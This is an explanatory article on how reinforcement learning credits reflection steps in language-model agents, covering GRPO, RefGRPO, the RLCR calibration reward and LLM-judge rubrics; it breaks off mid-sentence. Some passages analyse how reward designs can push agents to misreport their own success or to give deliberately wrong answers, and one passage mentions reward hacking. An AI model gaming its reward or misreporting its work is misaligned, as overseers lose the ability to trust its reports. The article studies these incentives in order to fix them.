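# Rewarding reflection in reinforcement learning agents: how intermediate reasoning steps get credit

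## What does it mean to reward a reflection step?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. The model writes a command, software runs it, and the output comes back as text for the model to continue from. Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. In the simplest version, the score depends only on whether the final result is correct.

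As they work, agents also often write comments that check a result, label an answer right or wrong, or explain why an attempt failed. A reflection step is text in which an agent assesses, checks or explains its own earlier reasoning or actions. Several recent training methods give this text its own score, in addition to the score for the final result.

### One attempt by a database agent

Database queries make a good test case because a computer can check the answer and the agent gets concrete feedback before it has to commit to an answer. In *Closing the Reflection Gap*, Zhu (2026) trained small open models to answer English questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language.

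Suppose an agent is asked how many customers ordered something in March. It first reasons that the orders table has a date column, so counting its March rows should give the answer. Its action is a query that counts those rows, and the database returns an observation, 412. The agent then writes a reflection, noting that the query counted orders, so a customer who ordered twice appears twice and the answer is probably wrong. In Zhu's setup, each reflection includes a single digit, 1 if the agent judges that the query worked and 0 if not, so here it writes 0. Zhu allows up to six turns, so the agent writes a second query that counts distinct customers, gets 305, and reflects again, this time with a 1. It submits the second query as its final answer. The training software then checks that answer and issues a reward, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, which the agent never sees during the attempt.

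A rollout is one whole attempt, from the question to the final answer, and the outcome reward is the score at the end. A process reward is a score for an intermediate step, and a reflection reward is a process reward for a reflection step. Zhu's reflection reward is very simple. The agent gets a small bonus when its last digit agrees with the outcome reward.

### From a score to a change in the model

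A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Researchers call this rule for choosing the next token the policy. Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine those probabilities.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, write out the basic policy-gradient update. In slightly simplified notation it is

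θ′ = θ + η · r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x),

averaged over many rollouts. Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the prompt, y for the text the model wrote, r for the reward and η for a small step size. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the probability of y fastest. Multiply it by a reward of 1 and the parameters move that way; multiply it by 0 and they stay put. The log-probability of a rollout is a sum with one term per token, so every token in a rewarded rollout gets its push. Nothing in the formula depends on what the tokens mean, and useless ones become likelier along with the rest.

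The raw reward is a poor multiplier, though. If an agent already solves a question nine times in ten, a failure is more informative than another success. Practical methods therefore subtract a baseline from the reward to get the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout or step did than the baseline. With a baseline of 0.9, a success has an advantage of +0.1 and a failure has an advantage of −0.9. Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely.

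*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training methods distribute credit, gives the textbook definition of a single step's advantage as A = Q(s, a) − V(s). V(s) is the average final reward from situation s onward, and Q(s, a) is the average after taking action a there. Suppose the agent succeeds in half of its attempts at the March question, but in 80% of those where its first query counts distinct customers. That query has an advantage of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Estimating these averages for every step requires extra attempts from every intermediate point, which Yang and colleagues say takes a prohibitive amount of computation for long reasoning.

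### Four rollouts under GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) avoids that overhead. The Chinese lab DeepSeek introduced it for mathematical reasoning, and most of the work on reflection rewards builds on it. The trainer samples several rollouts of the same prompt, and each rollout's advantage depends only on how it compares with the others. For this reason, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), practitioners often draw far more samples per prompt than they would with older methods.

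In Zhu's version, rollout k with reward r_k gets the advantage

A_k = (r_k − μ) / (σ + ε),

where μ is the mean reward of the group, σ is its standard deviation and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take four rollouts of the March question, each with a single query and a single reflection this time:

| Rollout | Final query counts | Reflection | Outcome reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
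| 1 | customers | "right" | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | customers | "wrong" | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | orders | "wrong" | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | orders | "right" | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. If only one rollout had succeeded, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The success would then get about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. Zhang and Yang and colleagues both write the advantage without dividing by the standard deviation, which would give +0.5 and −0.5 in the table. This difference matters more when a second reward is added.

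If all four rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. This is common on hard tasks. Yang and colleagues found that, on a set of Olympiad-level maths problems, more than 80% of groups had no successful rollouts at the start of training.

GRPO then applies the rollout's one number to every token the agent wrote in it. (The full objective also weights each token by how far its probability has shifted since sampling, and clips that weight so that no single update moves the model too far.)

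### Who gets the credit?

In rollout 3, the agent picked the right table, filtered the right dates and wrote valid SQL, but counted the wrong thing. All of its text gets −1 for that one mistake, including the reflection that correctly flagged it. In rollout 2, the needless doubt gets +1. Working out how much each step of a rollout contributed to its result is the credit assignment problem, which GRPO with an outcome reward does not address within a rollout.

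Some of the damage washes out with volume. A correct date filter turns up in successful rollouts too, and over many samples the pushes up and down partly cancel. How well that works depends a lot on how long the rollouts are, and agent tasks are long. These are the typical ranges in Zhang's survey:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 1 | 10,000–30,000+ |
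| Household and shopping tasks in text (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100+ | 100,000–500,000+ |

In a long task, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang first estimates that the signal per action is roughly 100 times worse in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn one, but later in the same survey writes that length alone doesn't determine a universal multiplier. The later statement is safer because the noise also depends on the baseline and on how the actions vary together.

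Late mistakes are also common. Yang and colleagues located the first error in failed maths solutions and found that more than 60% came after the 50th step. An outcome reward treats all the correct steps before such an error, fifty or more of them, as bad.

Steps are also harder to judge when agents use tools, because these agents see only part of their surroundings. The database agent sees query results but never the whole database. Opening with a query that lists the column names may be the right move, even though it doesn't answer the question. A query that looks foolish in hindsight may have been the best choice given what the agent had seen. In Zhang's assessment, most current methods do not separate bad decisions from missing information.

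Methods that try to divide the credit differ in the size of the unit they score. In Zhang's survey of 69 papers up to July 2026, the units range from single tokens to segments, such as a line of reasoning, to whole steps or turns, with a further level for teams of agents. For the database agent, a token might be the SQL keyword DISTINCT, while a turn includes the reasoning, the query and the reflection. A turn is therefore too coarse for judging reflection, because one score cannot separate a bad query from the accurate criticism that follows it.

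Methods described as rewarding reflection also differ in which text receives the reward. Zhu scores the reflection but adds the bonus to the reward of the whole rollout, so the query's tokens share in it. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (Bensal, Jamil and colleagues, 2025) trains only on the text of the reflection by setting the advantage of all other tokens to zero.

### Where the idea came from

The choice between scoring results and scoring steps predates agents. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, made the first thorough comparison on a language task, using grade-school maths. In one matched pair, the final-answer error rates were similar, at 16.6% for a model trained on final answers and 14.8% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The models differed more in their reasoning. Among solutions with a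 correct final answer, 12.4% of the first model's contained a faulty step, against 4.4% of the second's, though the human raters disagreed enough that the ranges around those two figures overlap. In 2023, on the harder MATH dataset, process supervision also gave clearly better final answers, and a model trained on 800,000 step-by-step human labels solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems. The number of labels required partly explains the later interest in step rewards that need no human labeller.

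*Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023) had agents write a note about each failed attempt and put the last few notes in the prompt for the next attempt. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in ALFWorld. The model's parameters never changed and the notes earned no reward, so the model's existing ability limited their quality. Shinn and colleagues named credit assignment as the hard part, since a useful note has to identify where the attempt went wrong. Rewarding reflection combines this practice with process rewards, so the agent still writes notes, but training now aims to improve them.

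### Three activities under one name

Researchers use the word "reflection" for at least three activities, which differ in what the agent has to go on.

Re-checking happens inside a single chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, without any new information from outside. The database agent would be re-checking if it drafted a query and checked it for mistakes before running it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of reflection as the text between two successive candidate answers, and measures it in eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. In most cases, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one.

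An agent judges after feedback when it has seen its query return 412 and must decide whether the query was right or wrong. Zhu distinguishes this from older research in which a model states its confidence based only on its own answer. Zhu found agents surprisingly bad at judging after feedback, having expected it to be easier because a query result or an error message gives the agent strictly more evidence.

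An agent explains a failure later still, after something outside it has established that the attempt failed. Bensal and colleagues tell the model that its answer was wrong, ask for "a short explanation that will help you do better next time", and let it try again with the explanation in view. This helped even before any training. On Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an equation reaching a target number, one 7-billion-parameter model went from 31.7% correct on the first try to 38.0% after the second. I would not credit the whole gain to the explanation, because some second tries would have succeeded without one.

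 Bensal and colleagues report no retry without an explanation to compare it with.

A result about one of these activities need not hold for the others. The maths models in Kang and colleagues' study rarely changed their answers, but they had received no new information that might have given them a reason to, so the result does not show that reflecting after an error message has as little effect. The gains in Bensal and colleagues' experiments depend on an external check that identifies each failure, so they do not show that an agent could detect failures unaided. An agent that re-checks its own work can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, which the external check prevents by limiting retries to failed attempts.

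## What does a reward for the final result alone teach an agent about reflection?

A reward for the final result is the simplest option because nobody has to decide what good reflection looks like. There is also a decent argument that nothing else is needed. If a reflection makes success more likely, it will appear more often in successful rollouts, and training will on average make it more frequent.

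### Why the final score might be enough

Suppose that after the database returns 412 in the earlier example, the agent writes in half of its rollouts that this looks wrong, and that 70% of those rollouts succeed because it goes on to count distinct customers. In the other half, it writes that 412 looks right, submits the query and fails. The average success rate is 35%, so the doubt has an advantage of +0.35 and the approval has an advantage of −0.35. Individual rollouts give a noisier signal, because 30 of every 100 in which the agent expresses doubt still fail. Training makes the reflections in those 30 less likely, but the 70 successes outweigh them. The agent learns to doubt this kind of result even though nobody has scored its reflections.

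The argument holds only if there are enough rollouts to average out the noise and the reflection comes early enough to change what the agent does. For example, the agent can act on a doubt about its first query, but a verdict on its last query comes too late to affect its behavior.

### The evidence from DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero is the best-known case of reflection appearing under an outcome reward. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO directly from a base model, which has only learned to predict text (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). The model received equally weighted rewards for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning inside the required tags. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

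The researchers also counted ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they were five to seven times as frequent at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. In one solution, the model interrupts its work to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here". Researchers have argued about "aha moments" ever since.

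These counts are hard to interpret. The trainers doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the new setting may explain part of the spike in "wait". The word list also includes "but" and "however", and longer text contains more of almost every word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that R1-Zero's correct answers to 500 maths questions were about eight times as long as the base model's. If DeepSeek's figure is a count per response, these words may not make up a larger share of the text than before.

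*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons for not scoring the reasoning with a process reward model, which is a model trained to score intermediate steps. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the model earns reward in a way that defeats its purpose, and retraining the scorer takes more computation. The researchers grant that process reward models are good at picking the best of several answers, and they do not treat their own failed attempt as proof that the approach cannot work.

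These objections apply to a model that grades arbitrary reasoning. They are much weaker when the reflection has a fixed format and makes a claim that a program can check later, as with the single digit in Zhu's experiments.

### Did the training create the reflection?

*SRPO* (2025), a report on another large reinforcement learning run, describes the same trend as DeepSeek, with little checking early in training and then increasing reflection and backtracking. Its researchers concluded that the model had developed an ability to verify its own work. But the model could already have had this habit before training and only used it more often as training went on.

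Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already produced a fair number of self-reflections, including "Aha" and "wait", before any reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that these likely came from the base model's training text, which was drawn from the web and included a good deal of worked reasoning and many answers written by OpenAI's models.

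*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, looked for reflection earlier, in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers took 40 snapshots of the open OLMo-2 models during that stage, gave each one a piece of reasoning with a mistake in it, added the word "Wait," and checked whether the model recovered. At least one recovery occurred in 231 of 240 combinations of snapshot and dataset when the mistake came from another source, and in 154 when it was the model's own. A combination needed only one recovery to count, though, and the researchers supplied the "Wait," which an agent would have to produce unprompted. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a small pretrained Qwen model did reflect unprompted on maths problems, but far less often than a version fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

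The most thorough test so far, *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs from base models that did not use the word, maths accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in 17 of them. Open-Reasoner-Zero went from 10.8% to 91.4% on a set of 500 maths problems and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other typical openings, such as "hmm" and "let me check", did not replace it. By contrast, of 14 models that also started from base models without the word but were fine-tuned on reasoning traces, 13 began using it.

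The vocabulary of reflection seems to come mostly from training data. It is harder to tell when the behaviour began because, as Kou and colleagues acknowledge, a model can check its work without saying so. DeepSeek's researchers partly addressed the concern about borrowed traces by training Qwen2-Math-7B with outcome rewards. That model was released before the first public reasoning model, so it is unlikely to have seen such a model's traces. After training, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. This shows that outcome rewards can improve reasoning without borrowed traces, but not that reflection caused the improvement.

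### What the outcome reward does to an existing habit

Outcome rewards can make reflection more useful in a model that already reflects. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3, a later model in the same open family, partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. Before reinforcement learning with a reward for final answers alone, "wait" followed 47.1% of the flawed solutions and 19.9% of the clean ones. Afterwards, it followed 73.7% of the flawed solutions and 25.4% of the clean ones. The model raised more false alarms, but it caught many more errors. This is the best direct support for the argument about 412.

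Training can also remove the habit. In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 512 correct solutions full of sentences beginning with "Wait", and then trained it on outcomes. The word no longer appeared in a sample of about three million tokens, yet accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, so the word was evidently unnecessary. It is unclear why one training recipe made the word more common and another eliminated it.

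More reflection also doesn't reliably mean better answers. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 R1-Zero answers to each question in a set and compared those that contained reflection with those that did not. On nearly half of the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate. This comparison is slightly biased against reflection, since a model has more to reflect on when an attempt is going badly.

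Part of the growth in length may come from the algorithm. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does. Training therefore favours long wrong answers over short ones, whether the extra text is useful checking or padding. Zhu's version of GRPO removes this bias by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

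### The verdict after the last query

All this evidence concerns reflection that comes before the final answer. Zhu's agents also judge their last query after seeing its result, and the case for outcome rewards alone does not hold for these judgements. In the four rollouts of the March question, the accurate criticism of a wrong query got an advantage of −1, and the needless doubt about a right query got +1. Zhu calls this a credit-assignment mismatch and argues that it trains agents to hide real errors and doubt real successes.

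That is correct for each rollout, but it overstates the average effect. When the query is wrong, training also makes a mistaken "I succeeded" less likely, which leaves more probability for "I failed". The agent writes its last digit after choosing its final query, so the digit cannot affect the reward. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues give the standard proof that a term that does not depend on the chosen token adds nothing to the expected update.

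The cancellation is easy to check by hand. Take ten rollouts that end in the same wrong query, and suppose the agent writes 0 in two of them and 1 in eight, which matches its current probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. With an advantage of −1, each written 0 pushes the raw score for 0 down by 0.8 units, and each written 1 pushes it up by 0.2. Two times 0.8 is 1.6, and so is eight times 0.2, so the agent ends up no more and no less likely to admit failure. (Clipping and the reuse of older rollouts disturb the balance slightly.)

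Outcome rewards therefore don't push the last verdict in any consistent direction. It shifts by chance and as training changes the rest of the model, which shares the same parameters. Outcome rewards can affect earlier verdicts in a multi-turn task, because those verdicts can decide whether the agent tries again. I think outcome rewards leave the last verdict untrained more than they train the agent to be dishonest, but either way that verdict needs its own reward to become reliable.

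### Zhu's bonus for an accurate verdict

Zhu calls the remedy RefGRPO. It replaces the outcome reward r with

r̃ = r + α · c,

where c is 1 if the agent's last digit matches the outcome and 0 if it does not, and α is the weight. With α = 0.1, a right answer earns 1.1 with an accurate verdict and 1.0 with a mistaken one, while a wrong answer earns 0.1 or 0. The bonus depends on the digit, so the pushes no longer cancel. It needs no human labels and no second model, because the training software already knows both the digit and the outcome. In the default schedule, α is 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training and 0 after that, so that the last third concentrates on getting the queries right.

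Zhu trained on 4,660 questions, with eight rollouts per question, and tested on five benchmarks: four variants of Spider, a standard test of turning English into SQL, and the harder BIRD. The models were a 3-billion- and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and a 3-billion-parameter Llama. The comparison runs used the same algorithm and settings without the bonus. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the 7B model with up to six turns per question scored as follows:

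| 7B model, multi-turn (%) | Before training | Outcome reward only | RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 68.7 | 75.1 | 76.5 |
| Reflection accuracy: verdicts that match the outcome | 73.1 | 76.2 | 77.8 |
| Underconfidence: "I failed" verdicts on right answers | 54.3 | 44.4 | 7.7 |
| Overconfidence: "I succeeded" verdicts on wrong answers | 25.0 | 22.8 | 22.4 |

The bonus greatly reduced underconfidence. Before training, the agent was wrong more often than right when it said "I failed", and outcome rewards alone improved this only modestly. With the bonus, it was nearly always right when it said so. Task accuracy was also 1.4 points higher than in the outcome-only run, so the bonus did not make the agent's queries worse.

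Overconfidence barely moved, however, and the reason is that the agent hardly ever wrote "I failed". Zhu's figures allow an estimate of how often it did. An agent that always writes 1 has a reflection accuracy equal to its task accuracy. Each correct "I failed" adds to that figure and each mistaken one subtracts from it, so

reflection accuracy − task accuracy = f · (1 − 2u),

where f is the share of answers that the agent marks as failures and u is the underconfidence rate. On the Spider variant that requires domain knowledge, for instance, RefGRPO's figures give (74.2 − 72.7) / (1 − 0.2), or about 2%. Worked out benchmark by benchmark and averaged, the outcome-only agent marked about 6% of its answers as failures and the RefGRPO agent about 2%, when roughly a quarter of the answers were wrong. By the same arithmetic, the outcome-only agent caught about 15% of its failures and the RefGRPO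 agent about 7%. Its admissions of failure became far more trustworthy, but it made fewer of them and missed more errors.

The bonus encourages this. Writing "I failed" is the better choice only when the answer is more likely wrong than right, and an agent that succeeds three times in four will seldom expect to be wrong. On BIRD, where even the RefGRPO agent got almost 40% of the questions wrong, its reflection accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 66.3% for the outcome-only agent, a drop that the average over five benchmarks doesn't show.

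The underconfidence rate also depends on how good the agent is at the task. As an agent improves, a larger share of the answers it marks as failures will be right, even if its ability to tell right from wrong stays the same. Under outcome rewards, the multi-turn 3B model's underconfidence rose from 18.7% to 36.5%. Its task accuracy also rose, from 57.2% to 72.5%, which alone would have lifted the underconfidence rate to about 31%. Most of the increase is therefore due to better queries rather than worse judgement.

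The results with a single query per question are stronger. For the 3B Qwen model, underconfidence fell from 23.7% under outcome rewards to 1.3% with RefGRPO, and reflection accuracy rose from 76.6% to 79.7%. With a constant weight of 0.1, the model also identified 30.2% of its failures, compared with 26.3%. The Llama model improved less, with underconfidence falling from 30.9% to 23.5%.

### The effect of the weight

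Zhu also varied the weight, using the 3B Qwen model with several turns:

| Weight α | Task accuracy (%) | Reflection accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (outcome reward only) | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| 0.1 throughout | 72.5 | 76.5 |
| 0.2 throughout | 71.5 | 77.4 |
| 0.1, then 0 | 72.9 | 76.3 |

A larger constant weight gave better verdicts, but a weight of 0.2 lowered task accuracy by a full point. The schedule had the best task accuracy, with slightly lower reflection accuracy than a constant weight of 0.1. Those two settings differ by only a few tenths of a point, which is too little to rank them confidently. The trade-off at 0.2 is clearer, and it fits the explanation that a larger bonus reduces the outcome's influence on the update.

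### Letting the agent grade itself

If an agent's verdicts are informative, they should be able to replace the outcome reward. Zhu tested this by continuing to train two partly trained 3B models, one from an outcome-only run and one from a RefGRPO run, using the digit each agent gave as its verdict as the only reward. This phase did not train the agents on their reflection text, so they could not raise their reward directly by learning to write more 1s.

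The RefGRPO model improved from 67.1% to 69.9% on single-query questions, while the outcome-only model rose only from 68.3% to 68.8%. The outcome-only model soon gave a verdict of 1 on nearly every rollout, which made the rewards in each group almost identical and left the advantages near zero. The RefGRPO model kept giving a verdict of 0 about 17% of the time, so its rewards still varied enough to learn from. A full RefGRPO run with real outcomes reached 70.2%, only slightly higher. I find this the most convincing result in the study, because the verdicts had to be useful for something other than their own score.

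In a smaller test that had a similar result, Zhu sampled eight rollouts per question and counted only those that the agent had marked as successes. On single-query questions, this raised accuracy over the average of all eight by 1.6 points for RefGRPO and 0.6 points for the outcome-only model. With several turns, the gains were closer, at 1.1 and 0.9 points.

All of these experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters and one kind of task, in which a program can check every answer. The verdict was a single digit, so an agent that is 55% sure of its query and one that is 99% sure both write 1, and the bonus is calculated the same way for both.

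## How can a reflection be scored directly?

If Zhu's agent wrote a confidence between 0 and 1 instead of a single digit, the reward could depend on how sure it was. This is one of several ways to score a reflection by its content. Researchers have also used a second model to grade the text, applied fixed rules to labelled steps, checked whether a reflection makes the right answer more predictable, and compared an agent's stated belief with the belief its evidence supports.

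### Stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain that answer is, and finally a confidence q. Their method, RLCR, gives the rollout the reward

R = r − (q − r)²,

where r is the outcome reward, 1 or 0. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure in forecasting. If the database agent states a confidence of 0.8 and its query is right, it earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96. If the query is wrong, it earns 0 − 0.64 = −0.64. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.55 would have cost it only 0.30.

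A little algebra explains why the agent should be honest. Suppose that the answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is then

p · [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) · q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The agent earns the most on average when its stated confidence q equals p, its probability of being right, because any other confidence lowers the expected reward by (q − p)². With p = 0.6, an agent that states 0.6 earns 0.36 on average, while one that claims certainty earns 0.20. An honest agent earns p² on average, which grows with p, so it also has a reason to pick the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties.

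The second property is easy to lose. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but if it replaced the Brier score, an honest agent with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. By this arithmetic, a deliberately wrong answer earns more than any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes RLCR's immunity to the Brier score being bounded. The weight of the Brier term also matters. If it were doubled, an answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average, which is again less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

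Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one relevant paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model often had good reason to be unsure. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across ten groups of answers, sorted by confidence. The last column gives the probability that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.50 being chance level.

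| HotpotQA | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Brier score | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Outcome reward only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Outcome reward, confidence from a second model | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 |

The calibration term lowered accuracy by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error, but most of the improvement in Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, requires only that the model learn its average success rate. The outcome-only model's Brier score equals its failure rate, 0.37, which is the score a model gets by always reporting full certainty. A model that wrote 0.62 after every answer, regardless of the question, would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.24.

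The last column better measures how well it distinguishes one answer from another, and 0.69 is moderate. The outcome-only model's average probability for the tokens in its answer did slightly better, at 0.72, but was far too high as a measure of confidence.

The results on six other datasets are more encouraging, because a memorised average would not have helped with ranking there. RLCR scored 0.68 in the last column, against 0.50 for the outcome-only model and 0.58 for the second model. Its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 and 0.24, and its accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 53.9%.

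None of this shows that the written analysis matters. The reward depends only on the stated confidence, so a sloppy analysis that ends in the right confidence gets the same reward as a careful one. Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning about uncertainty may explain why the calibration carries over to new tasks. They also offer two explanations that don't involve the text: the confidence has to keep adapting as the model improves, and the same network both solves the problem and judges the solution. In a variant for maths, they first fine-tuned the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration, but accuracy on other subjects dropped significantly.

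*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also trains a model to solve problems and verify its own solutions at the same time. In both cases, scoring the words themselves would require a grader that can read them.

### A model as judge

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, use a strong general model such as GPT-4o to score reflections. Their method, RLERR, ranks five principles, starting with the most basic. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the query that returned 412 orders when the question was about customers.

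| Principle | What the reflection must do | A reflection that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Truthfulness | Judge the earlier step correctly | "412 is right." |
| 2. Constructiveness | Offer a valid fix or next step | "412 is wrong." |
| 3. Specificity | Locate the error | "Something is off, so I'll rewrite the query." |
| 4. Substantiveness | Check properly, for instance by deriving the result again | "It probably counts orders. Moving on." |
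| 5. Information gain | End a loop or open a new line of reasoning | The same objection for the third time |

The judge looks for places where the model stops to check itself, works out whether the previous step was correct, and gives a score from 0 to 10. An untruthful reflection cannot score above 2, however long or detailed it is. A truthful reflection that is vague or doesn't fix the error gets 3 to 5. One that finds and fixes an error gets 6 to 8, and the top scores are for verifying the answer by a different method or finding a real shortcut. The rubric has no obvious score for a solution that was right the first time and needed only a brief check.

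GRPO uses a single score for each rollout, even if the rollout contains one excellent reflection and one false alarm. The judge's assessment is much more detailed than Zhu's digit, but training applies the score to the whole rollout rather than to the specific sentences that earned it.

The judge's prompt contains the question and the model's reasoning but no reference answer, so the judge has to decide whether a step in a competition-level maths problem is correct without one. The rest of the rubric depends on that decision. Judging also takes a lot of compute. The training set has about 17,000 problems, so a single pass with eight rollouts per problem would require about 136,000 calls to the judge, each with up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning.

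Before the reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on critiques of its own solutions, keeping only critiques that reached the correct answer. The average score over four benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after fine-tuning and to 65.1% after RLERR. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it rose from 47.2% to 47.3% and then to 50.7%.

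How much of the second gain came from the judge is hard to establish. The ablation covers the smaller model on one test, AIME 2024. With either the outcome reward or the reflection reward alone, accuracy levelled off at 42% to 44%, and with both it peaked near 49%. But in the main results the same model, trained with both, scores 44.2% on the same test, which is about where the single rewards ended up. The highest point on a training curve is a flattering figure, particularly on a test with only 30 problems. (The training objective as written also contains only the judge's score, although Wang and colleagues describe the full method as combining it with an outcome reward.)

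They also measure reflection with an "effective reflection ratio", the share of all reflection words that appear in correct solutions. This ratio rises automatically with accuracy. If every solution contained the same number of reflection words, the ratio would equal the accuracy.

On AIME 2024, the 7B model started with an accuracy of 55.6% and a ratio of 0.26. Together, these figures imply that an average wrong solution contained about 3.6 times as many reflection words as an average right one. After RLERR, accuracy was 63.1% and the ratio was 0.50, which brought the factor down to about 1.7. The model had become less prone to circling around problems it couldn't solve, or at least used fewer words when it did.

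A separate test measured criticism more directly by giving the 7B model one chance to criticise and correct another model's attempts at AIME 2024, 23.3% of which were correct. Before training, the 7B model fixed 3.3% of the problems and spoiled 6.7%, so accuracy fell to 20.0%. After the first stage of training alone, accuracy reached 33.3%. After RLERR, the model fixed 30.0% and spoiled 3.3%, for a final accuracy of 50.0%. Some of those fixes may have been fresh solutions, since the trained model can solve 63.1% of these problems alone. However, the untrained model could already solve 55.6% and still made the attempts worse, so the ability to solve the problems can't account for the whole difference.

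### Rules for labelled steps

A program takes less compute than a judge, but it needs a way to find the reflection and criteria for a good one. *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes reflections easy to find by having the agent tag its own steps as planning, exploration or reflection, among other types. Fixed rules then reward actions that contribute to solving the task. Training combines these rewards with one for the final outcome and, like GRPO, doesn't use a second network to estimate the value of each situation.

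For the database agent, a rule could reward a step tagged as reflection if it follows an error message and the agent's next query differs from the one that failed. A program can check both conditions from the log without interpreting the reflection, so the rule is fast and consistent. However, it would also reward a reflection followed by a different but equally bad query, and it would give nothing for a perceptive remark that its conditions don't cover. Each kind of environment also needs its own rules. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on text-based household tasks and science experiments, which suit this approach because the software records exactly which actions the agent has tried.

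Their 7-billion-parameter agent reached a success rate of 83.6% on the hardest split of unseen tasks. They attribute the gains to better reasoning, citing fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors. Improved reflection could produce both, but the agent also earned rewards for other kinds of step, and better planning or exploration would reduce redundant actions as well. The 83.6% is a result for the whole system, so crediting it to the reflection reward would be a mistake.

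### Progress toward a reference answer

Rules of this kind don't help with creative writing, where no program can check the result. In *OPERA*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) train models for such writing. They consider model judges too biased towards their own style and too sensitive to the order of the answers, so they use a reference response instead. After each reasoning step, they compute the probability the model assigns to that response, given the prompt and the reasoning so far. A step counts as a productive reflection if it raises this probability and contains a phrase such as "wait", "but" or "let me think".

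The reward for reflection is

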